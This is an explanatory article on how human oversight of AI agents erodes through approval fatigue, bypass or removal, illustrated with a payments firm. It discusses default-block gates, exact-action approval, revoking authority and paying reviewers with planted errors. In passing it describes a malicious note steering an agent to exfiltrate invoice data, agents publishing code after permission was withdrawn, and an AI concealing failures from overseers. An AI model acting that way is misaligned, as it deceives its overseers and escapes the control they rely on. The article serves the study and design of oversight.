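# Keeping human oversight of AI in place when people have reasons to remove or bypass it

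## What human oversight consists of and how it comes to an end

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is the work of watching an AI system and stepping in when it goes wrong. Many proposals for safe AI depend on it, and some laws require it. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, people must be able to oversee the systems it classes as high-risk. The need has grown with AI agents, which use language models to carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, such as rewriting a company's code or paying its bills. Much of the research is about whether a human reviewer can do the job well. A separate problem is that review takes time and money, and the people who pay for it usually have the power to cut it.

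*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate activity in which an organisation assigns someone to monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, set criteria or the law call for it. The paper measures effectiveness by how far oversight lowers the likelihood and severity of harm, so a reviewer who turns up every day but prevents nothing adds little. Its definition also places oversight inside organisations that have economic requirements to meet, and those requirements give people reasons to remove or bypass it.

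### The parts, in one example

In a firm that buys from several hundred suppliers, an AI agent might read the invoices, match them to orders and prepare 500 payments a day. The agent and the banking software that moves the money form the execution system, the machinery that carries out actions. The governance structure consists of the people, rules and powers that determine what the execution system may do and can stop it. In this firm, the governance structure includes the finance director, her written rule that a person must approve every payment, the clerks who approve them, and the administrator who holds the password to the agent's settings. A review gate between the agent and the bank holds each payment until an authorised person approves it.

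In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), a proposal for building software around agents, the system at such a gate pauses the action, shows the reviewer the context, records the decision and then resumes as the reviewer directs. So the clerk sees the supplier, the amount, the bank account and the matching order, and approves or rejects the payment before any money moves.

Designers generally require human approval for only some actions. Under the scheme in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), an agent may read and search freely. It may send an email or edit a file without waiting, provided the user is told and can undo it. It needs explicit approval before it deletes data or sends money. Some designers go further and propose default-block systems, such as *LERA* (2026), in which no action runs until a human approves it. A default-execute system carries out actions unless someone stops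 them.

If checking one payment properly takes two minutes, checking 500 a day takes 1,000 minutes, or 16.7 hours, which is the work of a little over two full-time clerks. The agent already does the preparation, so review is most of the labour left in the process and the obvious place to save money. Any firm with a budget therefore has a reason to cut review, even if nobody there is careless or dishonest.

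### Oversight and control

In ordinary speech, "oversight" covers both the clerk's approval and the yearly audit. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) separates them. It uses "control" for operational measures that act before or during an action to prevent failure. It uses "oversight" more narrowly, for policy work and for measures after the event that find errors, repair them, or give people a reason to avoid future ones. In the payments firm, the clerk's approval is control, and so is a cap in the banking software that refuses any transfer above €50,000. The director's policy, the audit and the effort to recover misdirected money are oversight.

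The distinction matters because prevention always requires control. An auditor may discover that the agent has been paying a fraudulent supplier, but somebody or something still has to stop the next payment. Where errors are easy to reverse, correcting them afterwards can be good enough. Manheim and Homewood note that banks catch some fraud as it happens and some later, while they can still reverse the transaction. Once a thief has withdrawn the money, the bank can no longer do this. In its *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending, tells agencies to give priority to preventive controls.

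Control does not always need a person. A car's fuel-injection system runs too fast for anyone to supervise, so engineers set its limits in advance. This works because they can specify the whole system and the situations it will encounter. Nobody can do that for an agent that handles whatever arrives in an inbox, so some human judgment has to stay in the process. Managers also partly decide where control ends and oversight begins. In Manheim and Homewood's example, a quality inspector at the end of an automated production line is part of the control system if the "system" is the whole plant, but an overseer if it is only the machines.

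An approval step gives a person control only if their decision can change what the agent does. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) lists the positions a person may occupy, from setting the goal or approving a plan to confirming a transaction or investigating an incident afterwards, and each comes with different information and a different workload. If an agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the person has been notified but has no control. A record of approval can hide this, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that an approval step may show only that someone clicked before an action that the click could not alter. It suggests following a single action through the whole approval process to check whether a rejection blocks every path and whether a modified action needs fresh approval. For example, if the agent corrects an account number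 after a clerk has approved a payment, the payment ought to go back to the clerk.

### Three endings

Suppose the firm begins with a real gate, at which two clerks spend two minutes on each payment and can refuse it. The least noticeable way to lose this gate is for the review to weaken while the written procedure stays the same. After approving thousands of payments and finding almost nothing wrong, the clerks begin to skim them. This is approval fatigue, the habit of approving requests unread after many routine ones. Management often makes it worse by not replacing a clerk who leaves, or by setting a target for payments cleared per hour. Gaube and colleagues list productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance among the things that undermine oversight. At ten seconds each, the day's 500 payments take 83 minutes. The clerk gets home on time and the manager meets the budget, though neither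 decided to end the review.

The temptation to bypass oversight is even stronger with agents, because the reviewer is often the person who wants the job done. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this double role and recommends that nobody oversee an output whose approval would benefit them. Under that rule, a clerk whose bonus depends on prompt payment could not review an agent's payments.

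*The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting* (Kasneci and Kasneci, 2026) uses the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where a person remains in the procedure but lacks the practical capacity to judge independently, for example because they have too little time, evidence or authority. An outsider would not notice, because the log still holds 500 approvals a day, each with a name and a time. A near-perfect approval rate may mean that the agent is very good or that the review has become a formality. Distinguishing the two requires other evidence, such as the time spent per case or the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. Some review is probably fictional from its first day. According to *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Ben Green compared 41 government oversight policies with research on how people work with computers, and concluded in 2022 that people generally could not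 perform the functions those policies gave them.

In a bypass, the gate and the rule stay in place, but some payments no longer go through them. Whoever controls the settings makes the change, perhaps the administrator or a head of accounts with a deadline to meet. One change lets the agent send anything under €1,000 without asking. If nine payments in ten are that small, the clerks have 50 left to read, which takes 100 minutes. The firm saves nearly as much time as it would if the clerks gave every payment a ten-second glance, and suppliers get their money sooner. The clerks still read the large payments properly, so bypass is arguably more defensible than glancing at everything.

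Developers of AI agents treat bypassing human oversight as an ordinary option. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build these systems, describes autonomy as a setting that an operator can adjust for each task and tool. According to *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026), the permission levels in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, range from asking before any dangerous action to a mode named "bypassPermissions", which has no permission checks.

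Much of this loosening is sound. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve every action in a long chain, and would let developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. The main question is what counts as demonstrating reliability. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* advises builders to consider automatic approval for any type of action that users always approve. This is reasonable if users read what they approve. If they have stopped reading out of fatigue, their approvals are no evidence about the agent, and following the advice would exempt those actions from human approval indefinitely.

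An outsider who asked for the firm's policy would read that a person approves every payment. To find out that many payments go out without approval, she would have to compare the approval log with the bank statement, which lists far more payments.

Removal happens in the open, at least inside the firm. The finance director or the board abolishes the rule, disbands the review team or takes away its right to refuse. For a public rule, a minister or a legislature does this. Whoever removes the oversight gains the whole 16.7 hours and is free of colleagues who can say no. Outsiders can compare the new text with the old one if the rule was public. Otherwise, suppliers and customers may learn of the change only when a payment goes astray. The earlier endings make removal easier to justify, because clerks who have rejected nothing for a year look like a waste of two salaries.

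The director may be right. The agent may make fewer mistakes than tired clerks do, and Manheim and Homewood accept that in some settings supervision is unnecessary or its drawbacks outweigh its benefits. They ask anyone who reaches this conclusion to state it clearly and give their reasons, including the drawbacks and benefits.

### Durability

Durability is how well oversight survives when the people who own, run or pay for the system have reasons to weaken, bypass or remove it. A gate that one person can switch off unnoticed in an afternoon has very little durability. It has more if switching it off requires the consent of several people with different interests, makes whoever does it lose something, or leaves a record that an outsider can read. For the oversight to survive, someone has to keep reading the payments, because clicking to approve them out of habit can continue for decades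 without protecting anyone.

Auditors call the problem management override of controls. *International Standard on Auditing 240 (Revised)* (2025), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), warns that an auditor is more likely to miss fraud by managers than fraud by employees, partly because managers can frequently override the controls that stop employees from committing similar frauds. Most people who cut back the review of an AI agent commit no fraud, but like these managers, they can override a control that binds the staff below them.

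Security is a different property, which concerns people with no authority over the gate, such as a thief with a stolen password, or the AI itself, which might conceal a failure from its overseer. Engineers answer these threats with permissions, encryption and isolation, all of which leave someone in control of the gate. Even if neither the agent nor any intruder could get past the firm's gate, the director could still have it removed. The reverse is also possible. A law might require the firm to keep its clerks reading every payment for twenty years, while a thief approves transfers under a clerk's name.

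The faster an agent works, the more reason its owner has to cut human review. If an agent makes 5,000 payments a day and each takes two minutes to review, the reviews take 167 hours, a day's work for 21 clerks. Mitchell and colleagues observe that agents already produce steps and outputs faster than their users can meaningfully review them. The owner could slow the agent to the clerks' pace, but that would make the technology less valuable, a dilemma that *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) argues that oversight can undermine an agent's core value, which is its ability to operate autonomously.

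Forms of review that take less of people's time help keep oversight in place, up to a point. The *Singapore Consensus* recommends batch review, help from other AI systems, and human decisions at defined points, which developers and users choose according to risk and reversibility. But these methods also leave fewer approvals, each covering more actions. When an agent works through a long task under a single approval, changing one setting can remove human approval from the whole task.

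Errors can then accumulate for longer before anyone notices. At 500 payments a day, a mistake that takes a five-day working week to discover can be repeated 2,500 times. It may not be possible to reverse the damage, because a rollback needs a safe earlier state to return to, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that irreversible actions may leave none.

Human checks are also hard to restore once they have been removed. Mitchell and colleagues cite the "irony of automation", which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983. The more a system does by itself, the more its operators' skills fade and the less ready they are to take over when it fails. A firm that dismissed its invoice clerks and later wants to bring back human checks has to find people who can tell a genuine invoice from a convincing fake, when nobody in the office has read an invoice for years.

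## Making approval a technical condition of action

A changed setting could end the payments firm's review because its banking software was able to send money without a clerk. One answer is to build the software so that it cannot. In *LERA*, the default-block proposal of January 2026, independent researcher Jing Liu criticizes automated systems for treating human judgment as an add-on. Liu says they have components for setting goals, choosing actions, carrying them out and learning from the results, but none that determines whether the system should act at all. A system with an added approval workflow or emergency stop can still run if that safeguard is removed.

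LERA, short for Linda Energy Reliability Architecture, has two parts, a judgment layer and a governance gate. The judgment layer takes in whatever bears on the decision, which may include software analysis, fixed rules and a person's opinion, and produces a signal that the action may go ahead. It cannot carry out the action itself. The governance gate lies on every path to execution and blocks the action until it receives that signal, which only the judgment layer can produce. Liu compares the arrangement to a circuit breaker, which lets no current flow until it is closed.

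The proposal rests on two axioms. The first is that whether a system can act depends on permission and never on ability, so a more capable agent has no more freedom to act than a less capable one. The second is that an action must result from a judgment, not merely follow it. In Liu's notation, execution E is defined only if the gate's authorisation G(J), which depends on the judgment J, has been satisfied, so without a judgment there is no pending action for anyone to rush.

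### One payment through the gate

Say the agent prepares an €8,400 payment to a packaging supplier. In a default-execute design, the payment might go to the bank at five o'clock unless a clerk stops it. If the clerk is ill or the review screen has crashed, the supplier gets the money anyway.

Under LERA, the payment stops at the closed gate. The clerk compares it with the order and records her approval. The judgment layer then signals the gate, which confirms where the signal came from, and the banking software transfers the €8,400. If she rejects the payment or doesn't respond, the money is not transferred. She cannot send it herself, because her screen can only issue permissions.

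A system can block every action that isn't explicitly permitted, or allow every action that isn't explicitly forbidden. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), a founding text of computer security, Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the first design because its mistakes are easier to notice. They tend to block something legitimate, and the person affected soon complains. Mistakes in the second design tend to let through something that should have been blocked, which may go unnoticed. For example, a supplier who hasn't been paid will call, but one who has been paid twice may not. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* applies the same principle to approval prompts, recommending that the agent pause if the user does not answer.

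Blocking action when approval is missing is safe, but the delays annoy people. Whenever the clerk is away, invoices visibly pile up, and the case for relaxing the rule gets stronger. Liu deliberately accepts delay where the consequences are irreversible. *LERA* is a conceptual paper without a working system or an experiment, so it offers no evidence on how long a firm would tolerate the delays.

Other designs that put human authority into the software require less. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes a central layer that enforces written policies while the system runs. Authorised people must be able to supervise, validate or override all critical decisions. The "or" matters because a system could meet this requirement by offering only an override, and a decision would then take effect unless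 somebody used it.

### What makes a gate enforceable

*Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, set out the requirements for such a gate. It introduced the reference monitor, a component that checks attempts by users or programs to reach protected data. The monitor must check every attempt, resist tampering, and be small enough for someone to verify that it works.

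For the payments firm, "always invoked" means that no route to the bank avoids the gate. The simplest way to ensure this is to keep the bank credentials away from the agent. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a system in which a separate custodian holds the credentials, checks the user's approval and carries out only the matching operation. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of gates that reuse earlier answers. If the clerk approved a supplier in March, a gate that reuses her answer in June may be acting on a decision she has since changed.

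A tamper-resistant approval requirement can't rely on the agent's own instructions, because the model may not follow a prompt telling it to ask before paying. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) argues that an independent control outside the model must be able to refuse each tool call. A check close to the model has more information about the task but less power to stop the action, while a check at the bank can stop any payment but may receive only a valid credential and an amount. The paper therefore recommends checks at several layers.

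A gate can be made small enough to meet this requirement. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) built one whose central decision module has 227 lines of code and works unchanged for services as different as a ticket system and a code repository. Computer-checked proofs cover its main guarantees. In speed tests, a complete protected operation typically took 47 to 57 milliseconds. Nearly all the delay therefore comes from the clerk's two minutes, which better software would not shorten.

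Practice has been uneven. Smith (2012), in *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles*, found that some of the principles had become staples of the profession, while simplicity and checking every access had "failed to thrive". For AI agents, Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, examined 63 public papers and documents. Forty clearly showed how the agent's access to tools worked, but only six clearly showed where the checkpoints were. These counts measure what developers disclose, and some may have better controls than they describe.

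One principle that did catch on is splitting authority between people. Separation of duties assigns the steps of a transaction to different people, so that an employee who adds a supplier to the system cannot also approve payments to that supplier. A two-person rule requires two people to agree on the same step. Saltzer and Schroeder compared this to a lock with two keys. Once different people hold the keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust can open it. Their examples were bank safe-deposit boxes and the firing of nuclear weapons.

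A second reader for every payment would double the firm's 16.7 hours of daily review. Requiring one only for payments above €10,000 would add 50 minutes if 25 of the 500 payments exceed that amount. The rule protects the firm only as long as the two clerks can disagree. If the finance director can order both to approve, the decision is effectively hers alone.

### Approving one exact action

A clerk who approves "pay the packaging supplier" has not approved a specific amount or account. European rules already address this problem for online payments by requiring each payment's confirmation code to be tied to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either invalidates the code.

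Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, extend the rule to agents. In their view, an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent could not have produced the approval, and only if the approval commits to exactly the action that then runs. In the system they built, a gateway on a separate machine uses the actual command to write the description that the approver reads. The approver signs it on a phone, and the gateway runs only the stored command. The agent may add an explanation, which appears in a box marked as untrusted.

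An approver's accuracy can depend heavily on who describes the action. Kodathala and colleagues had 15 current language models act as approvers. The models caught 30% of attacks when they read the agent's own description and 98% when they read the gateway's. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a flaw in the test material. The experiment included no human approvers, so it does not show how much the gateway's description would help them.

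Products on the market have fallen short of this standard. Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, covering flaws that have all since been fixed. In 12 of them, the approval did not cover what the product then did. In the other five, the approval stayed valid after the facts it depended on had changed, such as when a script was rewritten or a policy became stricter.

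### Withdrawing approval halfway

Five minutes after the clerk approves the €8,400 payment, a colleague tells her that the supplier's bank details look wrong. Zhou and Zhang explain that whether she can still stop the payment depends on how far it has got. If the request has not left the firm, withdrawing the approval blocks it. Once the bank has the request, cancelling the agent's credential does not stop the payment, and the firm needs the bank's cooperation. If the connection failed midway, the firm does not know whether it has paid, and should treat the money as possibly spent until the bank confirms whether the payment went through.

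Longer tasks are harder to stop because an agent may have passed work to other agents or left jobs in a queue. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, show that a queued action can still take effect after a firm has received confirmation of a cancellation, revoked the agent's credential and watched its process end. Their protocol withdraws the agent's authority at its source, has each outside service set up a barrier to refuse actions under that authority, and then accounts for everything still in transit. It reports the work as stopped, not stopped or unknown, and never treats a lack of response as evidence that the work has stopped. In a small set of test runs, a scheduled action still went through after a cancellation alone or a withdrawal at the source alone, but the service refused it when the barrier was added.

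Checking approval again just before an agent acts also helps. Santos-Grueiro gave agents software bugs to fix and publish, then withdrew permission to publish before they had finished, without telling them. With three of the five models, a system that checked only the state of the files published the code in all 12 runs. A system that also checked the approval published none of it, and in 11 of 12 runs the agent followed its instructions to use a test site for which it had separate permission. Such a check can therefore enforce a withdrawn approval without stopping all work. However, Surapani and colleagues reviewed 89 sources and found no standardised mechanism for withdrawing an agent's authority mid-task.

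### Who may change the gate

Liu describes the gate as non-bypassable, but qualifies this in the paper's glossary, which says that nobody can bypass such a condition "without altering the system's architecture itself". Somebody can always do that. For example, the finance director can ask the firm's administrator to install a version of the banking software that has no gate.

The firm could get the same result with a much smaller change. LERA's judgment layer may use fixed rules, and Liu leaves the choice of who or what judges to those who govern the system, so the firm could make the exemption for payments under €1,000 one of those rules. The signal would come from the right layer, the gate would accept it, and both axioms would hold, although nobody had read the invoice. Liu writes that responsibility for irreversible actions has to stay with people, but nothing in the architecture enforces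 this. Kodathala and colleagues acknowledge the same limit in their system, where approval cannot stop anything that the policy already allows.

Control over payments therefore belongs partly to whoever can change the gate and its rules. Zhou and Zhang distinguish choosing within an existing permission from widening that permission, which requires someone with the authority to do so. The firm might require both the administrator and the head of internal audit to approve any change to the gate. This safeguard depends on who can change the requirement and who appoints the head of audit. If the finance director holds these powers, she can replace an auditor who refuses and get her way a month later. The firm can give the powers to the board instead, but shareholders can replace the board.

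Adding more software does not end this regress, because each new layer needs its own administrator. Shariff (2026), in *The Authority Resolution Framework*, argues that AI agents shift power within an organisation to whoever sets their objectives and permissions. Shariff would govern that person's authority with the same framework used for the agents, which moves the problem up a level. The paper is more helpful on the gap between documented and practised authority. A firm's rulebook may give the board control of the gate while a contractor has the only working password. Shariff proposes ways to measure this gap but has not yet tested them.

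Mathematical proof does not end the regress either, because Santos-Grueiro's guarantees assume that people issue approvals honestly, that the policy lists every relevant fact, and that every protected action passes through the check. The people who run the firm decide whether these assumptions remain true. In his chapter *Requirements and Technology for Computer Security*, the computer scientist Butler Lampson makes the general point that technology alone is not enough for a trusted system.

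The regress stops at people, contracts or law. The firm's agreement with its bank might require two signatures on large transfers. The bank is a separate company with its own liability, and it will refuse a transfer that has only one. To change the agreement, the director has to ask the bank, which will probably want to see a decision of the board. If a statute requires the review, she has to break the law or persuade a legislature to amend it. Contracts and statutes can change too, but changing them requires the agreement of someone outside the firm who does not share the director's reasons for wanting the review gone. Dividing power over the rules like this depends on institutional design, and the engineering of the gate contributes little to it.

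### Emergency exceptions

A gate that nobody can open in an emergency is itself dangerous. If both clerks are ill on payday, a strict default-block system leaves the staff without wages. In a hospital, it might delay an order for oxygen. LERA makes no provision for such emergencies. Liu rejects exceptional overrides, and observes that in urgent conditions people skip approvals, downgrade them or record them afterwards. The observation is fair, but a firm without an official exception will probably improvise one, or remove the gate after the first time it blocks the payroll.

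Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* uses a shop's emergency exit to illustrate a better arrangement. People inside can use the exit in an emergency, outsiders cannot get in through it, and it has an alarm. The firm's equivalent might be an override that releases one named payment if two managers approve it, expires within an hour and automatically notifies the auditor.

Exceptions become routine when they are quicker than the normal procedure. If the clerks are a day behind and the emergency route takes five minutes, every manager with an impatient supplier will treat the payment as an emergency. They can do so honestly, because paying late does cost money. The number of uses is a good warning sign. Illness and power cuts can explain two a month, but at twenty a day the firm is using the exception as its normal way to pay bills, and the auditor has stopped reading the notifications.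 Hiring a third clerk would probably help more than a stricter definition of "emergency", for the same reason that factories get better results from safety interlocks that do not slow the work.

Standing permissions are exceptions too. Surapani and colleagues warn that people asked to reauthorise too often will grant broad "remember my approval" permissions. Zhou and Zhang would let a system reuse an approval only while its original conditions still hold, and would group related operations into one request with clear limits. The clerk could approve the packaging supplier's twelve monthly invoices at once, up to a stated total and payable to a single account, but she would have to approve a thirteenth separately.

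### Approval without consideration

Liu says that LERA addresses whether a judgment takes effect, not whether it is correct. A gate can confirm that the signal came from the clerk, but not that she read the invoice. Surapani and colleagues make a similar distinction for digital signatures, which can prove that the holder of a key approved something but not that a person understood and intended the result. They see no way to close this gap with more cryptography.

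In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to each approve or reject twelve requests from an agent, half of which were unsafe. In one scenario, a user wants an agent to send an auditor only the totals of some supplier invoices. A malicious note leads the agent to prepare a file of raw invoice data. The agent then asks to send the file to the auditor, and the request looks harmless because the recipient and the tool are both allowed.

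| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

With an ordinary prompt, people let through more than half of the unsafe requests. Most of the improvement came from giving them more information. It is uncertain whether rearranging the same facts helped, because the statistical range for that comparison includes zero effect. Better decisions also took about twice as long, and such delays tempt firms to cut review.

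Every one of these approvals would have satisfied LERA, including the bad ones. The volunteers also had easier conditions than those in the payments firm. They made twelve decisions in about 20 minutes, and half the requests deserved a refusal, so approval fatigue had little time to set in. The glossary in Saltzer and Schroeder's paper defines a "prescript" as a rule that people must follow before they get access, and describes its benefit as "an opportunity for human judgment". A gate can guarantee that opportunity, but it can't ensure that people use it well.

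### Harder to remove quietly

A default-block system is still worth having because payments stop if clerks stop reviewing them. In a default-execute system, the payments would continue, so review could gradually lapse without anyone deciding to end it. To restart blocked payments without a clerk, somebody has to change the software or its rules. That takes time, especially if a second person must agree, and it can leave a record with a name and a date. Kang and colleagues would require such a record for every model, rule and policy, from design to retirement.

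The record's value depends on who can check it. Kodathala and colleagues examined ten of the software environments in which agents run and found that none produced a record of approval that a third party could verify, so an outsider investigating a company would have to trust that company's own log. In the researchers' own system, anyone with the approver's public key can check the signature on an approval. A firm could sign changes to the approval gate in the same way. If the firm had to show an auditor the record, she could then establish whose key had authorised the gate's removal, and when.

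## Why paying people to check AI gets more expensive as AI improves

The payments firm can install software that holds every payment until a clerk approves it, but it still has to get the clerk to read the invoice. The finance director can see whether a payment turns out to be correct but not how closely the clerk read the invoice, so she might offer a bonus for each correct payment. This works while the agent makes plenty of mistakes. Once mistakes are rare, a clerk who approves everything unread earns almost the same bonus as one who checks every line.

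Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the school's business journal, they found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as AI becomes more reliable. A rational firm may then give up on human review even where a person and an AI together would produce the best outcome. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) extends the result to any pay scheme based only on accuracy and proposes a way around it.

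### The price of attention

Let p be the probability that the AI gets a task wrong. The reviewer chooses an effort e between 0 (approving unread) and 1 (full attention), which takes c(e) of her time and concentration. If the AI has made an error, she catches and corrects it with probability q(e). A wrong result gets through only if the AI errs and she misses it, so the chance of a correct result is 1 − p(1 − q(e)).

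Suppose the firm pays a reward R for each correct result. The reviewer's expected gain is R[1 − p + p·q(e)] − c(e), and she raises her effort until a little more would cost her as much as it earned. At that point

R·p·q′(e) = c′(e),

where q′ and c′ are the rates at which detection and cost rise with effort. The error rate p appears on the left because extra effort changes her pay only when there is an error to find.

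For illustration, Yin and colleagues use q(e) = e and c(e) = e²/2. If money is measured in euros, full attention to one payment costs the clerk €0.50 for two minutes' work, or €15 an hour. The equation becomes R·p = e. To get an effort of 0.5, at which the clerk catches half of the agent's errors, the firm must set R to 0.5/p.

| AI error rate | Reward per correct payment | Expected pay per payment | Pay per error caught |
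|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | €5 | €4.75 | €95 |
| 1 in 100 | €50 | €49.75 | €9,950 |
| 1 in 1,000 | €500 | €499.75 | €999,500 |

Each time the agent's error rate falls tenfold, the reward rises tenfold, and the pay per error caught rises about a hundredfold because there are also a tenth as many errors to catch. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the firm would spend almost €250,000 a day on oversight of its 500 daily payments and catch one error every four days.

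The clerk's effort costs her only 12.5 cents per payment in every row. Nearly all the rest of her pay is what economists call a rent, or pay beyond what the work costs the worker. At the lowest error rate, she would expect €499.50 per payment even if she approved everything unread. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar effect in investment work, where better AI raises the worker's rent because it makes success more likely even when the worker shirks.

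### How far the result extends

Yin and colleagues prove two theorems. One applies when a reviewer cares only about her average earnings and her pay rises linearly with the number of correct results. Keeping her effort above any fixed minimum then requires expected pay of at least C/p, where C is a constant that depends on that minimum. Random spot checks do not reduce the expected pay required, because if the director checks one payment in twenty, the reward for each checked payment has to be twenty times as large.

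The other theorem covers any rule that bases pay on which results were correct, including bonuses for reaching a target and comparisons with other reviewers, as long as an extra correct result never lowers pay. The minimum pay is μ⁻¹(C·log(1/p)), where μ converts money into its value to the reviewer. For someone who cares only about average earnings, this is C·log(1/p). This minimum still grows without limit as the error rate p approaches zero, but it grows slowly. When the error rate falls from 1 in 10 to 1 in 1,000, the linear minimum rises a hundredfold, while this one triples.

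Both theorems assume that the reviewer knows the error rate, and that each additional bit of effort is at least as burdensome as the last and improves detection by no more than the last did. They also assume that pay can never be negative, which accounts for much of the expense. If 1 in 1,000 payments is wrong, a €500 fine for each one the clerk misses would motivate her as well as the €500 reward does. Base pay of €0.375 per payment would cover her effort and her expected fines. But she would earn €187.50 for a day's 500 payments and lose more than two days' pay for a single miss, so few people would take the job.

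The proof of the general theorem also requires a single pay rule to sustain effort at every error rate. A firm that knows its agent's error rate can do better by adjusting the rule. In the same example, a bonus of €824 for every run of 1,000 payments without a mistake would produce an effort of 0.5 for about €0.50 per payment. But the firm would have to find out whether all 1,000 were correct, which is the job it hired the clerk to do. Runs must also get longer as the agent improves. At one error in a million, a run would take 2,000 working days, and a clerk who learned of a mistake in the first month would have no reason to check the rest of the run.

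The theorems show that paying for accuracy gets harder as errors become rare, and that the ways around this need either harsh penalties or a lot of checking. They do not prove that every firm's review costs must rise sharply.

### Planting errors

Yin and colleagues propose sentinel tasks, which are test items with a planted or known AI error, mixed into the real work. Each task becomes a sentinel with probability ρ, and the reviewer gets a bonus b whenever she handles one correctly. She doesn't know which tasks are sentinels, so she has a reason to check all of them. Her best effort now satisfies

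ρ·μ(b)·q′(e) = c′(e).

The clerk's effort no longer depends on the AI's error rate. With the same simple formulas as before, effort is ρ·b, the share of tasks that are sentinels times the bonus for catching one. If 5% of tasks are sentinels and the bonus is €10, effort is 0.5 whether the agent errs once in ten payments or once in a million. The clerk then catches half of the sentinels, so the expected bonus is 0.05 × 10 × 0.5, or €0.25 per task. For the firm's 500 daily payments, that means 25 planted errors and €125 in expected bonuses, on top of base wages and the cost of preparing the errors.

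The firm has to pay more for closer attention. An effort of 1 would require a €20 bonus for each planted error caught, and since the clerk would then catch them all, the bill would quadruple to €500 a day. The firm could save preparation by planting fewer errors and paying more for each catch, but a clerk who dislikes risk would want extra pay for the less certain income. The firm must also keep any planted errors the clerk misses from reaching the bank.

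The paper's experiments used simulated reviewers. One used Pew Research Center survey data to estimate how many Americans approved of the candidates' messages after the 2020 election. An AI predicted each answer, and the reviewers corrected some of its mistakes. The new method needed about 80% less money than three methods without sentinels to reach the same precision. In a similar test on protein data, it saved about 70%. It kept its advantage when the reviewers responded to bonuses only a quarter to three quarters as strongly as the designers had assumed.

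These savings apply to a statistical estimate, where a formula can correct for the errors reviewers miss if the analyst knows how often they miss them. A payments firm cannot use a formula to correct its bank balance. The theory gives a good reason to try sentinels, but the experiments used simulated reviewers, who do not get bored, compare notes or resent being tested. They therefore provide no evidence of how real clerks would respond.

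### When reviewers recognise the tests

If clerks could identify every sentinel before putting in any effort, they would check only those, and the scheme would fail. Recognizing some sentinels weakens the scheme, because a clerk's effort depends on how likely she thinks it is that the ordinary-looking payment in front of her is a test. If she has learned from crude planted errors to put that chance at 1% instead of 5%, her effort on real payments falls from 0.5 to 0.1. Yin and colleagues simulated a milder case, in which the clerk's estimate was 80% of the true rate. Results were somewhat worse but still better than without sentinels.

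The most convincing sentinels are real AI mistakes that the firm caught and saved. But a good agent makes very few mistakes. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the payments agent makes one every two days, while the firm needs 25 sentinels a day. Saved mistakes may also stop resembling new ones when the firm upgrades its agent.

The alternative is to alter correct outputs, but the size of the change matters. If it is too small, a diligent reviewer may reasonably let it pass. If it is too large, such as billing an invoice to the wrong company in capital letters, anyone can spot it, so it tests very little. Yin and colleagues think the size matters less where finding an error is most of the work, as in proofreading. On that reasoning, an invoice with one wrong digit in the account number could be a good sentinel, since the clerk has to compare the digits to notice it.

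### What a rational firm does instead

Knowledge at Wharton lists three choices that are rational, under Bastani and Cachon's analysis, for a firm that doesn't solve the pay problem. The firm can limit or delay its use of advanced AI, rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable AI because it keeps people engaged.

Delaying adoption of a better agent protects review only while the firm can do without that agent, and competitors may not wait. There is some evidence for choosing a worse AI. *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) cites a 2022 field experiment in which Fabrizio Dell'Acqua gave recruiters AI assessments of differing quality. More precise assessments cut the recruiters' effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI. Bastani and Cachon suggest a more attractive version, an AI that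 is predictably strong at some tasks and predictably weak at others. If the agent reliably handles domestic invoices but often gets foreign ones wrong, the clerks know to check the foreign ones.

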